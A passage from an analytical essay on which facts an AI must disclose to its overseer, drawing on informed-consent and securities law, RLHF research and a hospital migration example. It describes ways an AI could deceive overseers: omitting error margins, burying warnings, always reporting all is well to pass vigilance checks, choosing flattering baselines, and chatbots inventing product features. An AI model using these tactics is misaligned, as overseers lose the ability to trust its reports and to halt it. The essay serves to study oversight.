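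This approach gives the overseer more to read, and it can't accommodate people who think a fact should stay out. Suppose the half-moved batch includes the record of the hospital's largest donor. One manager might count this as a reason for extra care, because donations pay for treatment, while another thinks a donor's record should get no special attention. If the hospital passes on every fact that anyone counts as a reason, it adopts the first manager's view over the second's. The hospital also has to say which views are reasonable, or it would have to pass on the overseer's horoscope if a member of staff thought it significant.

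### What a reasonable patient would want to know

The reasonable-overseer standard counts a fact as relevant if a reasonable person in the overseer's position would attach weight to it. It borrows the word "reasonable" from courts, which have used it for this purpose for decades.

In 1959 the surgeon William Spence operated on the spine of Jerry Canterbury, a 19-year-old FBI typist with back pain. Canterbury fell from his hospital bed the next day and was soon paralysed from the waist down. He recovered only partly. Spence had not told him that about 1% of such operations lead to paralysis. When Canterbury's mother asked if the operation was serious, Spence had said it was no more serious than any other. He later explained that mentioning the risk might put patients off surgery they needed. The trial judge ended Canterbury's lawsuit before the jury could decide it, but the D.C. Circuit, a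 federal appeal court, ordered a new trial in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972).

Most American courts at the time required doctors to disclose only what other doctors customarily disclosed. The D.C. Circuit objected that this let the medical profession set the limits of a right that belongs to patients. It also declined to require "full" disclosure, since no doctor can discuss every remote risk. It held that a risk is material if a reasonable person, in what the doctor knows or should know to be the patient's position, would probably consider it significant when deciding on the treatment. The test also covers a "cluster of risks", so a doctor can't dismiss several small risks one at a time. Doctors need not mention dangers that most people already know about, such as infection.

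The court allowed doctors to stay silent in an emergency, or if the information itself would seriously harm the patient. But it warned that doctors could use the second exception so often that the disclosure rule would have little effect. A doctor may not withhold a risk merely because the patient might then refuse the treatment.

A Scottish obstetrician, Dina McLellan, did that in the case behind the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Her patient, Nadine Montgomery, was diabetic, just over five feet tall, and expecting a large baby. Diabetic mothers have a 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders get stuck during a vaginal birth. When that happens, the risk of damage to the nerves of the baby's arm is about 0.2%, and the risk of brain damage or death from a trapped umbilical cord is below 0.1%. McLellan mentioned none of these risks.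 The baby's shoulders got stuck, and lack of oxygen left him with cerebral palsy.

McLellan testified that she kept quiet because a diabetic patient who heard about the risk would ask for a caesarean section, which she thought was not in mothers' interests. In the terms of the full-information test, she withheld the facts because she was confident that her patients' informed verdicts would differ from their actual ones. Lady Hale, one of the judges, wrote that this looked less like a purely medical judgement than a judgement that vaginal birth is in some way morally preferable. The case illustrates the circularity argument, since the doctor's choice of which facts to disclose depended on which treatment she preferred.

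McLellan treated uncertainty in the same way. She would have offered Montgomery a caesarean if she had expected the baby to weigh more than 4 kilograms, and her estimate was 3.9. She knew the scan could be wrong by 10% either way, but ignored this because taking it into account would have meant caesareans for nearly all diabetic mothers. The baby weighed 4.25 kilograms. An AI could do the same by reporting its best estimate of corruption and leaving out the margin of error.

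The lower courts had found for the health board, partly because the risk of grave injury to the baby was so small. The UK Supreme Court held that the material risk was shoulder dystocia itself, a major emergency whose treatment can involve pushing the baby's head back into the womb or cutting through a joint in the mother's pelvis. So the same danger could look negligible or substantial depending on which event someone described. A hospital's AI could likewise accurately report either a one-in-ten chance that the backup is corrupt or a tiny chance that any particular patient will come to harm.

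The court also said that materiality "cannot be reduced to percentages". It depends on how the risk would affect this patient's life, how much the benefits of treatment matter to her and what alternatives she has. A doctor also cannot satisfy the duty by bombarding a patient with technical detail, which counts against an AI that hands over ten million lines of disk logs.

Montgomery had repeatedly said she was worried about the baby's size but had not asked about specific risks, and McLellan said she would have answered if asked. The court held that the lack of a question did not excuse her silence, because the people who know least about the risks are the least able to ask about them. An AI that only answers questions would therefore fall short of the reasonable-overseer standard if its overseer didn't know to ask for the probability of corruption.

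### What a reasonable shareholder would want to know

Company law applies the standard when managers ask shareholders for a vote. In 1969, National Industries bought 34% of TSC and then proposed to acquire all its assets. The two companies sent TSC's shareholders a joint statement recommending the deal. Northway, a shareholder, sued, claiming that the statement omitted important facts. An appeal court held that a fact was material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important.

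Justice Thurgood Marshall found this too loose in the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). Under his opinion, an omitted fact is material only if it is substantially likely that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider it important when voting. With a lower threshold, managers afraid of being sued might "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information".

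Northway did not have to show that the missing facts would have changed anyone's vote. The rule was different in *Bagley*, the criminal case about materiality from which Marshall dissented nine years later. In Northway's case, Marshall reasoned that doubts should be resolved in the shareholders' favour, because courts can seldom be sure how shareholders would have voted and managers control what the statement contains. An AI that writes its own reports has the same control over their contents, so its overseer has the same claim to the benefit of the doubt.

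The U.S. Supreme Court added that a fact is material if a reasonable investor would see it as significantly altering the "total mix" of information. The statement had not mentioned that National's president chaired TSC's board. But it did disclose that National owned a 34% stake and had nominated five of the ten directors, so shareholders already knew that National had considerable influence. The Court refused to treat the omission as obviously material. It left questions of materiality to a jury or trial judge whenever reasonable people could disagree.

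An honest report can sensibly leave out what the reader already knows, since repeating it wastes time. But a manipulative AI can exploit this. If the first page mentions "routine disk wear", the AI can later argue that a failing disk adds little to the total mix of information. A reviewer would have to check whether the earlier words gave the overseer any idea of how serious the problem was.

Future events need another rule, because an unlikely event may still be important. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) held that the materiality of early merger talks depends on both the probability that the merger will happen and its significance to the company. If we apply this to the records example and multiply probability by loss, the risk of a corrupt backup scores 0.1 × 50 = 5. A one-in-a-thousand chance of sending records to strangers, with a loss of 2,000, scores 2. An even chance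 of slow computers in the morning, with a loss of 1, scores 0.5.

The score doesn't depend on whether the overseer would decide differently. For an overseer who puts the loss from corruption at 200, the risk scores 20, so the AI must report it even though that overseer would halt anyway. But a commentary on *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* points out that the formula sets no minimum score for reporting. The AI would have to report the risk of sending records to strangers if the threshold were 1, but not if it were 3. The commentary also warns that a jury may overestimate the probability of something that has since happened.

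### The reasonable person or this one

A filter based only on the reasonable person would miss facts that an unusual overseer has good reason to care about. The Australian case *Rogers v Whitaker* (1992), which the UK Supreme Court followed in *Montgomery*, concerned a woman who was already blind in one eye. An operation carried a risk of blindness in the other eye, which mattered more to her than it would to most people. Under the combined rule, a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would.

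The "or" makes this a broad filter. A failing disk is relevant even to an overseer who doesn't care about disks, because a reasonable overseer would care. If an overseer has told the AI about an earlier migration that lost patients' allergy records, the AI must report a small fault in the allergy table, even if most overseers would ignore it. Since the overseer's personal concerns can only add facts, the AI can't reduce what it has to disclose by making its overseer careless. It could still encourage an anxious overseer to worry about minor problems and then bury a serious warning among reports of them.

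The D.C. Circuit had considered using each patient's own view of what was important, and admitted that this would be best for the patient, but decided against it because doctors would have to guess that view. The combined rule meets much of this objection by holding doctors only to the concerns they know about or ought to know about. An AI that has worked with the same overseer for months may know a lot about their concerns, so it would have less excuse for overlooking them than a surgeon who has met the patient twice.

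The two courts also differ on how to establish the informed verdict once they have decided that a doctor should have disclosed a risk. The D.C. Circuit asked what a prudent person in the patient's position would have chosen, because injured patients will naturally say they would have refused treatment. The UK Supreme Court asked what Montgomery herself would probably have done, and concluded that she would have chosen a caesarean.

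The British approach suits the full-information test better. An imagined reasonable person helps to select the facts, and then the real overseer's values determine the verdict. On the American approach, the imagined person both helps to select the facts and determines the verdict, which comes close to what the circularity argument alleges. An unusually cautious overseer's informed verdict would reflect someone else's values instead of their own. Hindsight is still a problem, since an overseer who has just lost 200,000 records will be sure that they would have halted the migration. A hospital could reduce this problem by giving the omitted facts to the overseer, or to a colleague with similar priorities, before anyone knows the outcome.

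### Education or manipulation

The circularity argument is too strong for an ordinary decision like the hospital's. Somebody has to judge what matters, which views are reasonable and how large a risk must be before the AI reports it, but a hospital can make these judgements without deciding whether a particular migration should go ahead. Overseers who accept them can still disagree about whether it should. Someone could still decide a close case by choosing the risk threshold dishonestly, so the hospital should set the threshold before the AI makes a request.

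Jurors have some idea of what a reasonable patient or shareholder would want to know because they have all been patients and many have owned shares. They have much less experience to draw on if an AI changes what someone believes or values. People may then disagree about whether a fact counts at all, and deciding which views are reasonable can amount to deciding the verdict.

Alignment researchers ran into this difficulty in an online forum discussion about whether a corrigible AI could still manipulate people. One participant doubted that manipulation is a natural category, since people often influence each other subtly while sincerely trying to help. Another answered that it doesn't matter what the AI thinks it is doing, and that optimising its behaviour to have some effect on a person is the central case corrigibility should exclude. This seems too broad as a definition of manipulation,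 because an AI that rewrites a disk report until the overseer understands it is also optimising for an effect on a person.

A third participant imagined a user who asks an AI to help them survive. The AI converts the user to a religion because a congregation would support them, and the AI's overseer regards the conversion as education. The participant argued that no objective standard separates education from manipulation, so overseers must apply their own views or guess the user's. If they guess wrong, an AI that is trying to help ends up manipulating the user.

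Someone else proposed looking at what the user had asked for. On this view, an AI that disconnects its off switch is obeying if the user asked it to do that, but not if the user only asked to be kept safe. The proposer was unsure how to treat an AI that interferes with the user's thinking rather than its off switch, and conceded that the question might be fundamentally ill-defined.

The reasonable-overseer standard partly settles the religious case. People disagree about whether the conversion was good for the user, but almost anyone deciding whether to join a church would think it significant that the AI had recommended it to improve their chances of survival, and not because it thought the religion was true. The AI can disclose that without anyone having to judge the religion. If the user would still have joined knowing this, the influence passes the test.

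Some people would object even then, because they think an AI should not change anyone's faith for the sake of a support group. Others would see nothing wrong with it if the user knew. The standard can't be used to settle this disagreement, since both views are reasonable and the user has heard every fact that either side considers relevant. It matters whether someone asks the user before or after the conversion, because afterward the user may be glad of it whether or not the AI was honest.

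## Facts about consequences

There are strong reasons to include consequences among the facts an overseer must have. In the records example, the verdict depends on the +10 and −50, which summarize what would happen to doctors and patients. An overseer who never learns how such jobs turn out can judge an AI only by how convincing its reports are, and an AI can learn to write convincing reports. But the consequences of any action go on indefinitely, and many depend on luck, so a filter that admits consequences has to specify which ones.

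### Ratings that depend on a prediction

Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the chatbot's answers and training adjusts the chatbot to earn higher ratings. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this goes wrong when people rate advice before they know how it turned out. Their ratings then depend on their predictions of how the advice will turn out, which the chatbot can influence. A shopper who wrongly believes that a television has the right screen will still be pleased with the chatbot. Training therefore rewards the chatbot for raising expectations, for instance by inventing good features or playing down bad ones.

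Their analysis compares two ways of valuing a conversation. Let z be the shopper's state of mind afterwards, s the state of the world, and EU(s, z) the utility the shopper can expect from then on, which depends on z because the shopper's state of mind affects what they buy. Then

foresight value = 𝔼[EU(s, z)], with s drawn from the shopper's beliefs;

hindsight value = 𝔼[EU(s, z)], with s drawn from a separate model of the world.

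The chatbot can raise the first value just by changing what the shopper believes about the television, but to raise the second it has to change what the shopper does.

Liang and colleagues tested this in a simulated shop. Each customer needs one feature, such as 8K resolution, and chooses among three products. The chatbot can see the shop's information on every product's price and features, but the customer has to ask for it. Buying nothing has a true utility of 0, and buying a product without the needed feature has a utility of −1. Buying a suitable product has a utility equal to the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so a customer who pays $1,860 for an 8K television when the cheapest costs $1,438 gets about 0.77. Similar simulations covered restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses.

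A large language model played the customers and compared pairs of conversations, either immediately or after seeing a simulated outcome. Liang and colleagues trained smaller models on 10,000 of these comparisons in each setting. In all three settings, training on immediate feedback raised satisfaction and lowered true utility. One shopping chatbot reached an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its customers' true utility fell to −0.71. Training the same model on feedback given after the simulated outcome resulted in a rating of 0.41 and a true utility of 0.18.

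They then ran the shopping task with 200 people. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained with hindsight. Participants chose whether to buy and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, and these choices determined the regret rate.

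| Chatbot trained with | First rating | Rating after outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

The first ratings of the two chatbots were almost the same, so on their own they give no reason to prefer either one. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, the first ratings also had no significant correlation with true utility. In terms of the full-information test, learning one more fact changed people's verdict on that chatbot but not their average verdict on the other.

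Hindsight training also helped with tasks other than shopping. On a set of tests for made-up answers, the model's average score was 0.44 before either kind of training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback, and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

*When Your AI Deceives You* (Lang and colleagues, 2024) showed that RLHF can produce deception when evaluators see only part of what happened, because the AI gains by hiding whatever would lower its score. Liang and colleagues extend this concern to what happens after the conversation, since an evaluator with a perfect transcript still wouldn't know whether the television was any good.

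### The designers chose which outcome to show

Buyers in the human study learned only whether the product met their requirement, not whether a cheaper one would have met it too. People who didn't buy anything learned nothing, so their satisfaction with a chatbot that had wrongly talked them out of a good purchase would not have fallen when the outcomes were revealed. The designers' relevance filter was sensible, but an AI trained on filtered outcomes learns to do well on those outcomes.

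In one of Liang and colleagues' simulations, a customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Option A has them and costs $950, option B has them and costs $770, and the shop doesn't know whether option C has them. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback falsely says that C has adjustable racks. The one trained with hindsight mentions only A, and the customer buys it. The racks do adjust, so the outcome looks fine, and the customer never learns that they overpaid by $180. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the customer not seeing how the other products would have turned out. When they gave the simulated evaluators complete information about outcomes, ratings matched true utility more closely.

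A hospital that judges its AI's migration of records by whether they arrive intact could have the same problem. The AI might learn to protect the records by locking doctors out of them all night, and the outcome report would still show a perfect migration.

### Outcomes from the AI's own model

Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and letting people suffer bad ones is unethical, so Liang and colleagues simulate outcomes instead. They argue that the simulation can come from the AI's own model of the world. To keep the AI from predicting that its own advice will work out well, they withhold that advice from the simulator. When a chatbot helps a customer choose a television, for example, the simulator receives the customer's choice and works out what follows. The simulator may make mistakes, but nothing the chatbot says to the customer can add to them or make the simulated television better.

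One test used the small chatbot's own model as the simulator instead of the much larger one. True utility after training was 0.12, compared with 0.18 with the larger simulator and −0.71 with immediate feedback. The smaller simulator predicted outcomes less accurately, but training with it still removed most of the harm.

The argument holds only if the simulator's input excludes the conversation. If the hospital's AI writes "the backup has passed its checks" in a report and the simulator reads that report, the simulated morning will probably go well. The argument also seems to require that training not change the simulator, since otherwise the AI could earn approval by making more optimistic predictions.

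Even when both conditions hold, the simulator can still contain an honest mistake. Suppose the simulator puts the chance of a corrupt backup at 0.01 when the evidence supports 0.2. The overseer sees 99 good mornings in every 100 and approves a job that looks worth 9.4 but is worth −2. The overseer is wrong even though the AI had no incentive to mislead anyone. A shop is an easy case because a list of features determines whether a television is suitable. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect may need a more elaborate simulation.

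### The same decision after a bad result

Showing people outcomes can also make their judgement worse. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, described a 55-year-old man with chest pain whose physician decided to go ahead with a bypass operation. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Students rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician had the same information in both versions.

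Only 20 students took part in that experiment, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome, in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Because everyone was told an outcome, the experiment can't show how much of the gap came from praise for success and how much from blame for failure. *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias* (Dolan, 2024) reports that experienced pilots show the same bias when they judge simulated flights.

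Warning people about outcome bias may not be enough. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but still gave higher ratings after good outcomes. In the larger study, the 44 people who said that outcomes should not count also gave higher ratings after a success than after a failure (1.71 against 0.96). Most of the other participants thought that outcomes should count, so a hospital can't assume that its staff agree on the principle.

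The bias also affects whom people trust. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, a student draws a card for herself and a partner, and both win $20 if it is red. She draws first from a mystery deck with an unknown number of red cards, and then from an ordinary deck that is half red. Switching decks is a mistake if her first card is red, because that suggests the mystery deck has many red cards, but it is sensible if her first card is black. So a student who loses both times has chosen better than one who wins both times. But of the partners who changed their minds about letting her choose again, 13 out of 14 became more willing after two wins, and 12 out of 15 became less willing after two losses. A hospital could likewise give an AI more freedom because its decisions happened to turn out well.

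### What could be foreseen and what luck brought

Baron and Hershey think outcomes are sometimes relevant to judging a decision. They distinguish information that only the decision-maker had, information that only the later judge has, and information that both had. If the judge knows everything the decision-maker knew, the outcome adds nothing to an assessment of the decision. Otherwise, the outcome is a clue to what the decision-maker knew, and it is especially useful when decision-makers have a motive to deceive.

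That last condition is a good description of an overseer's position. Suppose the hospital's AI reports a 0.1 chance of corruption. The overseer is 80% confident that the report is honest, but thinks there is a 20% chance that the AI believes the true figure is 0.5. Then the backup turns out to be corrupt. The probability that the AI lied rises to

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.10 / 0.18 ≈ 0.56.

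If the AI's logs prove that it believed 0.1, the corrupt backup is no evidence of lying.

One can separate luck from foresight by subtracting the expected value of the decision from its actual result. With an honest and well-supported 0.1, finishing the migration has an expected value of 4. If the backup is sound the result is 10, and luck contributed +6. If the backup is corrupt the result is −50, and luck contributed −54. These average out to

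0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × (−54) = 5.4 − 5.4 = 0.

Luck defined this way always averages zero, so it can't count for or against an approval beforehand. The informed verdict should therefore use the probabilities the evidence supported when the overseer decided. If the evidence supported a probability of 0.3, finishing was worth −8 and the approval was a mistake, even if the backup turned out to be sound.

In the earlier example, where nobody knows that the backup is corrupt, the AI's honest report therefore passes as long as no reasonable check would have revealed the corruption.

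The hindsight experiment is consistent with this. The chatbot's own table generally listed whether a television had 8K resolution, so participants who learned the "outcome" were mostly learning something the chatbot could have told them at the start. The experiment doesn't support blaming an AI for bad luck. Where luck does matter, training on many outcomes averages it out, and a hospital can do this too by looking at a long record. If an AI estimates a 0.1 chance of corruption for each of 100 independent backups, about 10 should be corrupt, and 30 would be far too many to explain by chance.

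A single case is harder to judge, because somebody has to work out afterwards what people could have foreseen. Hong and Henrich (2026), in *Chance Neglect in Performance Judgments*, found that people underestimate the role of chance in success and failure. Hindsight may also distort the assessment, though attempts to replicate Baruch Fischhoff's original 1975 experiment on this have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. Even so, a hospital can cheaply store the AI's probabilities and evidence before the job starts, so that a reviewer can assess them without knowing the result.

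### How far ahead

Even the foreseeable consequences an overseer must know about need a limit. James Lenman (2000) argued that most consequences of our actions are unknowable, and used this as an objection to consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an action depends on its consequences. Shiller's *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects* quotes his example. Around 100 BC, a bandit named Richard raids a village in what is now southern Germany and, on a whim, spares a pregnant woman named Angie. She turns out to be an ancestor of Adolf Hitler, so sparing her may have been a disaster when judged by all its consequences.

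Ordinary acts can have equally remote effects. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves imagines helping an old lady across the road. This delays several people by a few seconds, which delays others, and some of them will conceive a child that day. A delay of seconds changes which child they conceive, and therefore everything that child goes on to do. If finishing the hospital's migration tonight lets a nurse go home ten minutes earlier, that could have the same effect.

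One traditional reply is that effects fade over time, but the effects of a different child don't. Another is that good and bad effects cancel out. Greaves answers that random effects cancel only partly, and that their typical total grows with the square root of their number. For example, 10,000 independent effects of +1 or −1 leave a net effect averaging about 80 in size, enough to outweigh the 10 or −50 at stake in the migration. Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that one act will have better consequences than another over all time.

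Any version of the full-information test that admits all actual consequences fails. As far as anyone could tell, the informed overseer would be about as likely to say "halt" as "finish", whatever the AI had reported, so an honest report and a lie would each have about an even chance of passing.

Expected consequences are easier to handle. For any story in which finishing the migration leads to a dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which halting it does. The difference in expected harm between the two choices is (p − q) × D, where p is the probability that finishing leads to the dictator, q is the probability that halting does, and D is the harm the dictator would do. Greaves sets p and q equal because there is no reason to think either is larger, so the difference is zero however large D is.

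Lenman objects that this relies on a principle of indifference, under which we assign equal probabilities when the evidence favours neither side. The unrestricted principle leads to contradictions. If you know only that someone will take a book from a shelf, you could give "red" a probability of 1/2 because the book is either red or not, or a much smaller one because it could be any of many colours. Greaves replies that a restricted principle can still hold for such closely matched stories, even if nobody has yet formulated it exactly. *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) goes further and argues that practical reasoning needs the principle, although nobody can defend it independently.

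Greaves accepts that some remote effects don't balance in this way. Bed nets that protect children from malaria also change the size of the population. There are serious arguments that this is good and that it is bad, but they are of different kinds, so nothing justifies treating them as equal. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) denies that one can separate these cases from the simple ones, which would make the problem worse. The migration might have such effects too. If it goes well, the hospital may give more work to AI systems, which could prevent errors or leave the staff unable to cope in a power cut. The AI should mention these effects and admit that it can't weigh them, but it can leave out the dictator.

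### Testing the cut-offs

The first rule is therefore that a consequence is relevant only if the evidence suggests that the choice changes how likely it is. Many effects would meet this rule, so a hospital might also want a simpler limit.

A minimum *probability* is a poor cut-off. Greaves counts very unlikely effects as foreseeable if the action clearly changes their probability, and an overseer has good reason to do the same. Suppose the migration carries ten separate risks that nobody has yet included in the figures, each with a 0.5% chance and a loss of 100. A 1% cut-off would exclude all ten, even though their combined expected loss is 10 × 0.005 × 100 = 5, which is more than the 4 that finishing is worth.

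A minimum *size* fails in a similar way when many people each lose a little. If each of the hospital's 200,000 patients would lose 0.00005 in extra waiting because the AI finishes, the total is 10, but no single loss would reach any sensible threshold. A minimum size would also include every imaginable catastrophe, however unlikely. Multiplying probability by magnitude, as courts do for uncertain events, avoids both errors as long as the AI adds up related risks before applying the threshold.

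A limit on *time* is the easiest to administer. Liang and colleagues prove that looking only N steps ahead gives nearly the right comparison if N is large enough, but they assume that later rewards count for less. If each step counts for γ times as much as the one before, and rewards at each step vary by at most R, the error is no more than

γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ).

If each step is a day and R is 1, ignoring everything after 30 days causes an error of at most 0.38 when γ = 0.9, but as much as 73 when γ = 0.99. The cut-off is therefore safe only for someone who cares little about next month. A patient who has a severe reaction next year because of a missing allergy record is harmed just as badly as one who has it tomorrow.

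Shiller offers a reason for a time limit that doesn't discount anybody's suffering. If many events are matters of chance, they gradually erase the difference an action makes, much as a good shuffle makes the original top card irrelevant. Sparing Angie may have made Hitler possible without much changing the probability that *someone* like him would come to power. Shiller measures the remaining influence, or shift, by adding up the sizes of the changes in the outcomes' probabilities and halving the total. Raising a coin's chance of heads from 50% to 60%, for example, is a shift of 0.1. Shiller argues that the shift from an ordinary act quickly becomes tiny for the large political and social events that people care about.

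The argument depends on the world being indeterministic, which physics hasn't settled. Even if the argument is right about politics, some effects of a migration aren't changed by chance. If the hospital deletes its old system, an allergy record lost in the migration can't be recovered. The time limit should therefore depend on how long the effect lasts. An error may matter for only a few weeks if the old copy still exists, but for the rest of a patient's life if it has been deleted. A fixed limit of 30 days would also reward an AI for delaying problems until day 31.

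When no one can trace an action's effects, there may still be useful evidence about that type of action. *Clues for Consequentialists* replies to Lenman that, for statistical reasons, some patterns of action tend to have better consequences than others. An overseer can know how often hospitals regret deleting an old system before testing the new one, even though no one can know what effects this migration will have in 50 years.

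### Whose consequences

The shopping experiment measures only what happens to the customer, who also rates the chatbot. Most overseers judge work that also affects other people. If the records are lost, the head of IT will have a difficult week, but patients will suffer the worst harm and may never meet the person who approved the job. Without an account of what happened to them, the overseer might not learn of the harm.

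Leaving people out can reverse a verdict. Suppose the loss of 50 from a corrupt backup consists of 20 for the hospital and 30 for its patients, while the gain of 10 from finishing goes to the hospital. At a 0.2 chance of corruption, finishing is worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4

to the hospital alone, and −2 when the patients count too. An AI that reports "expected benefit to the hospital: 4" has told the truth and hidden the reason to halt.

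The omission needn't be dishonest. Greaves notes that the standard estimate of bed nets' benefits counts only the deaths they prevent among children under five. The effects on everyone else may well be larger in total, but they are much harder to measure. An AI asked for reliable figures will likewise tend to leave out people whose losses nobody has recorded. It can at least list the groups a decision affects, give the expected gain or loss for each where it has an estimate, and mark the others as unknown. The overseer then has to decide how much each group's losses should count.

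## Facts about counterfactuals and the AI's alternatives

Every gain or loss is a difference between two courses of events. An AI can say that finishing the migration is worth 4 only because someone has judged what would happen if the AI stopped. The overseer therefore needs some counterfactual facts, which are facts about what would happen, or would have happened, if someone had acted differently. The baseline is the course of events that the overseer compares with the AI's action.

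The baseline can determine whether an AI seems to help or harm. Tappin's *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial* describes an experiment in which people spent 15 minutes chatting with GPT-3, chatting with a stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Chatting with GPT-3 reduced loneliness about as much as chatting with a stranger, and the other two activities didn't reduce it. So the chatbot looks useful for someone who would otherwise watch videos, but makes no difference for someone who would otherwise talk to a stranger.

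Tappin finds the same ambiguity in the EU's AI Act, which bans manipulative techniques that lead people to take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken" and that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. As far as Tappin can tell, neither the Act nor its guidelines specify what "otherwise" means. It could mean without AI, with a different version of the same AI, or with whatever other information people would have found.

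### Three baselines for one migration

Suppose that without the AI, the hospital's staff would have moved the records by hand, slowly but safely, for a value of 6. Suppose also that the AI can check the backup before it continues. A perfect check raises the expected value of the decision to 9, but the delay reduces it to 8.

| Baseline | Value of the baseline | Finishing now, worth 4, is |
|---|---|---|
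| Halting now | 0 | 4 better |
| The AI never having acted | 6 | 2 worse |
| The best available alternative, checking first | 8 | 4 worse |

An AI that wanted approval would do best to mention only the comparison with halting. The overseer can still halt or check, so both of those baselines matter to tonight's decision. It is too late to do the whole job by hand, so the 6 from that option is a reason to use the staff next time, but not a reason to halt now, which would bring 0.

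Halting an AI has effects of its own. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, points out that even stopping an escalator without cause can injure riders. The AI Act requires that people be able to halt a high-risk system "in a safe state", but Perez notes that such rules rarely specify what a safe state is. Perez found binding requirements about stopping in only seven of forty AI governance instruments, and none of them fully explains what people must preserve during a stop or when the system may start again. If halting would leave doctors working through the night from two half-complete systems, the overseer needs to know that before accepting the 0.

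Researchers met similar problems when they tried to penalise AI agents for side effects, such as breaking a vase while carrying a box across a room. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) showed that simple baselines, the states against which side effects are measured, reward bad behaviour. If designers compare the world with its starting state, the agent has a reason to take a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer can eat it. Comparing the world with one in which the agent never acted removes that reason but creates a different problem. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt then has a reason to put the vase back afterwards and let it smash, because it would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

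The 2018 paper therefore favours comparing each state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action, along with a forecast of delayed effects. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example of how this can fail. An agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. Once the door is open, the vase will break by default, so the agent has no reason to prevent it. The designers can penalise the agent for opening the door, but the penalty is the same whether or not it closes the door afterwards. The 2020 paper recommends running the baseline from the beginning of the task instead, but leaves open how to choose the default course of action, which isn't always obvious.

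In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that the value achieved without any AI is the dividing line between beneficial and detrimental results. The best possible result can't be the dividing line, because an AI can fall short of it and still do good. In the table, using the AI and finishing now is detrimental by this standard, because the staff would have achieved 6 without it.

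To measure how bad a detrimental result is, Marklund and colleagues add the value of a world that has nothing to do with what people want. In the computer game Minecraft, this could be a random arrangement of blocks where a player has built a city. If V∅ is the value without the AI and V⊥ is the value of the unrelated world, an AI with expected value V is η-catastrophic when

V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅.

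Suppose a hospital with everything in it arranged at random would be worth 1,000 less than the hospital without the AI. An AI whose expected value is 50 below the no-AI baseline then reaches η = 0.05. The measure can help a hospital decide whether to use an AI at all, but an overseer in the middle of a job can't use it to work out which of the remaining options is best.

### Vigilance and caution

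Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, use the comparison with halting to define when people are in control of an AI. A human is vigilant, on their definition, if they request shutdown whenever continuing has a lower expected value than shutting down, given the information they have:

𝔼[U | pa^H] < 𝔼[U_{S=0} | pa^H] ⟹ H = 0.

Here U is the human's utility, pa^H is the human's information, U_{S=0} is the utility if the AI shuts down, and H = 0 is a request to shut down. An overseer who has seen the warning about the backup must halt the AI, because they value finishing at −11.4 and halting at 0. An overseer who hasn't seen it values finishing at 4 and may let the AI finish.

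The definition doesn't specify what pa^H must include. Even a human who knows nothing can be vigilant by always requesting shutdown. Carey and Everitt add only that people who know more about the AI's future behaviour can be vigilant while requesting shutdown less often.

The expected values do depend on how the AI behaves, so checking whether the overseer is vigilant detects some lies. If the AI reports that all is well only when the warning appears, the chance of corruption given that report is 0.36, and an overseer who trusts the report and approves isn't vigilant. But if the AI always reports that all is well, the report carries no information, finishing has an expected value of 4, and an overseer who approves is vigilant. The AI has still hidden every warning, and an informed overseer would have halted in the 14% of cases where one appears.

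According to Carey and Everitt, a cautious AI that ensures vigilance can't use deception or withhold information to avoid shutdown. That seems too strong, because vigilance requires only that people respond correctly to the information they have. Like the full-information test, it needs a relevance filter.

An AI could also avoid shutdown by making it so costly that a vigilant human has no reason to request it. Carey and Everitt close this loophole by requiring the AI to be cautious, which means that

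𝔼[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0,

where 0 is a level of utility that the human regards as neutral. They prove that an AI which is cautious, ensures vigilance and obeys every shutdown request has an expected value of at least 0 for the human. The argument is short. If continuing would be worse than shutdown, the human halts the AI and gets the value of shutdown. If not, the human gets at least that value by letting it continue. On average the human therefore does at least as well as under shutdown, and caution guarantees that shutdown is worth at least 0.

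This guarantee still allows manipulation that comes with large enough benefits. Carey and Everitt's example is an AI that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power.

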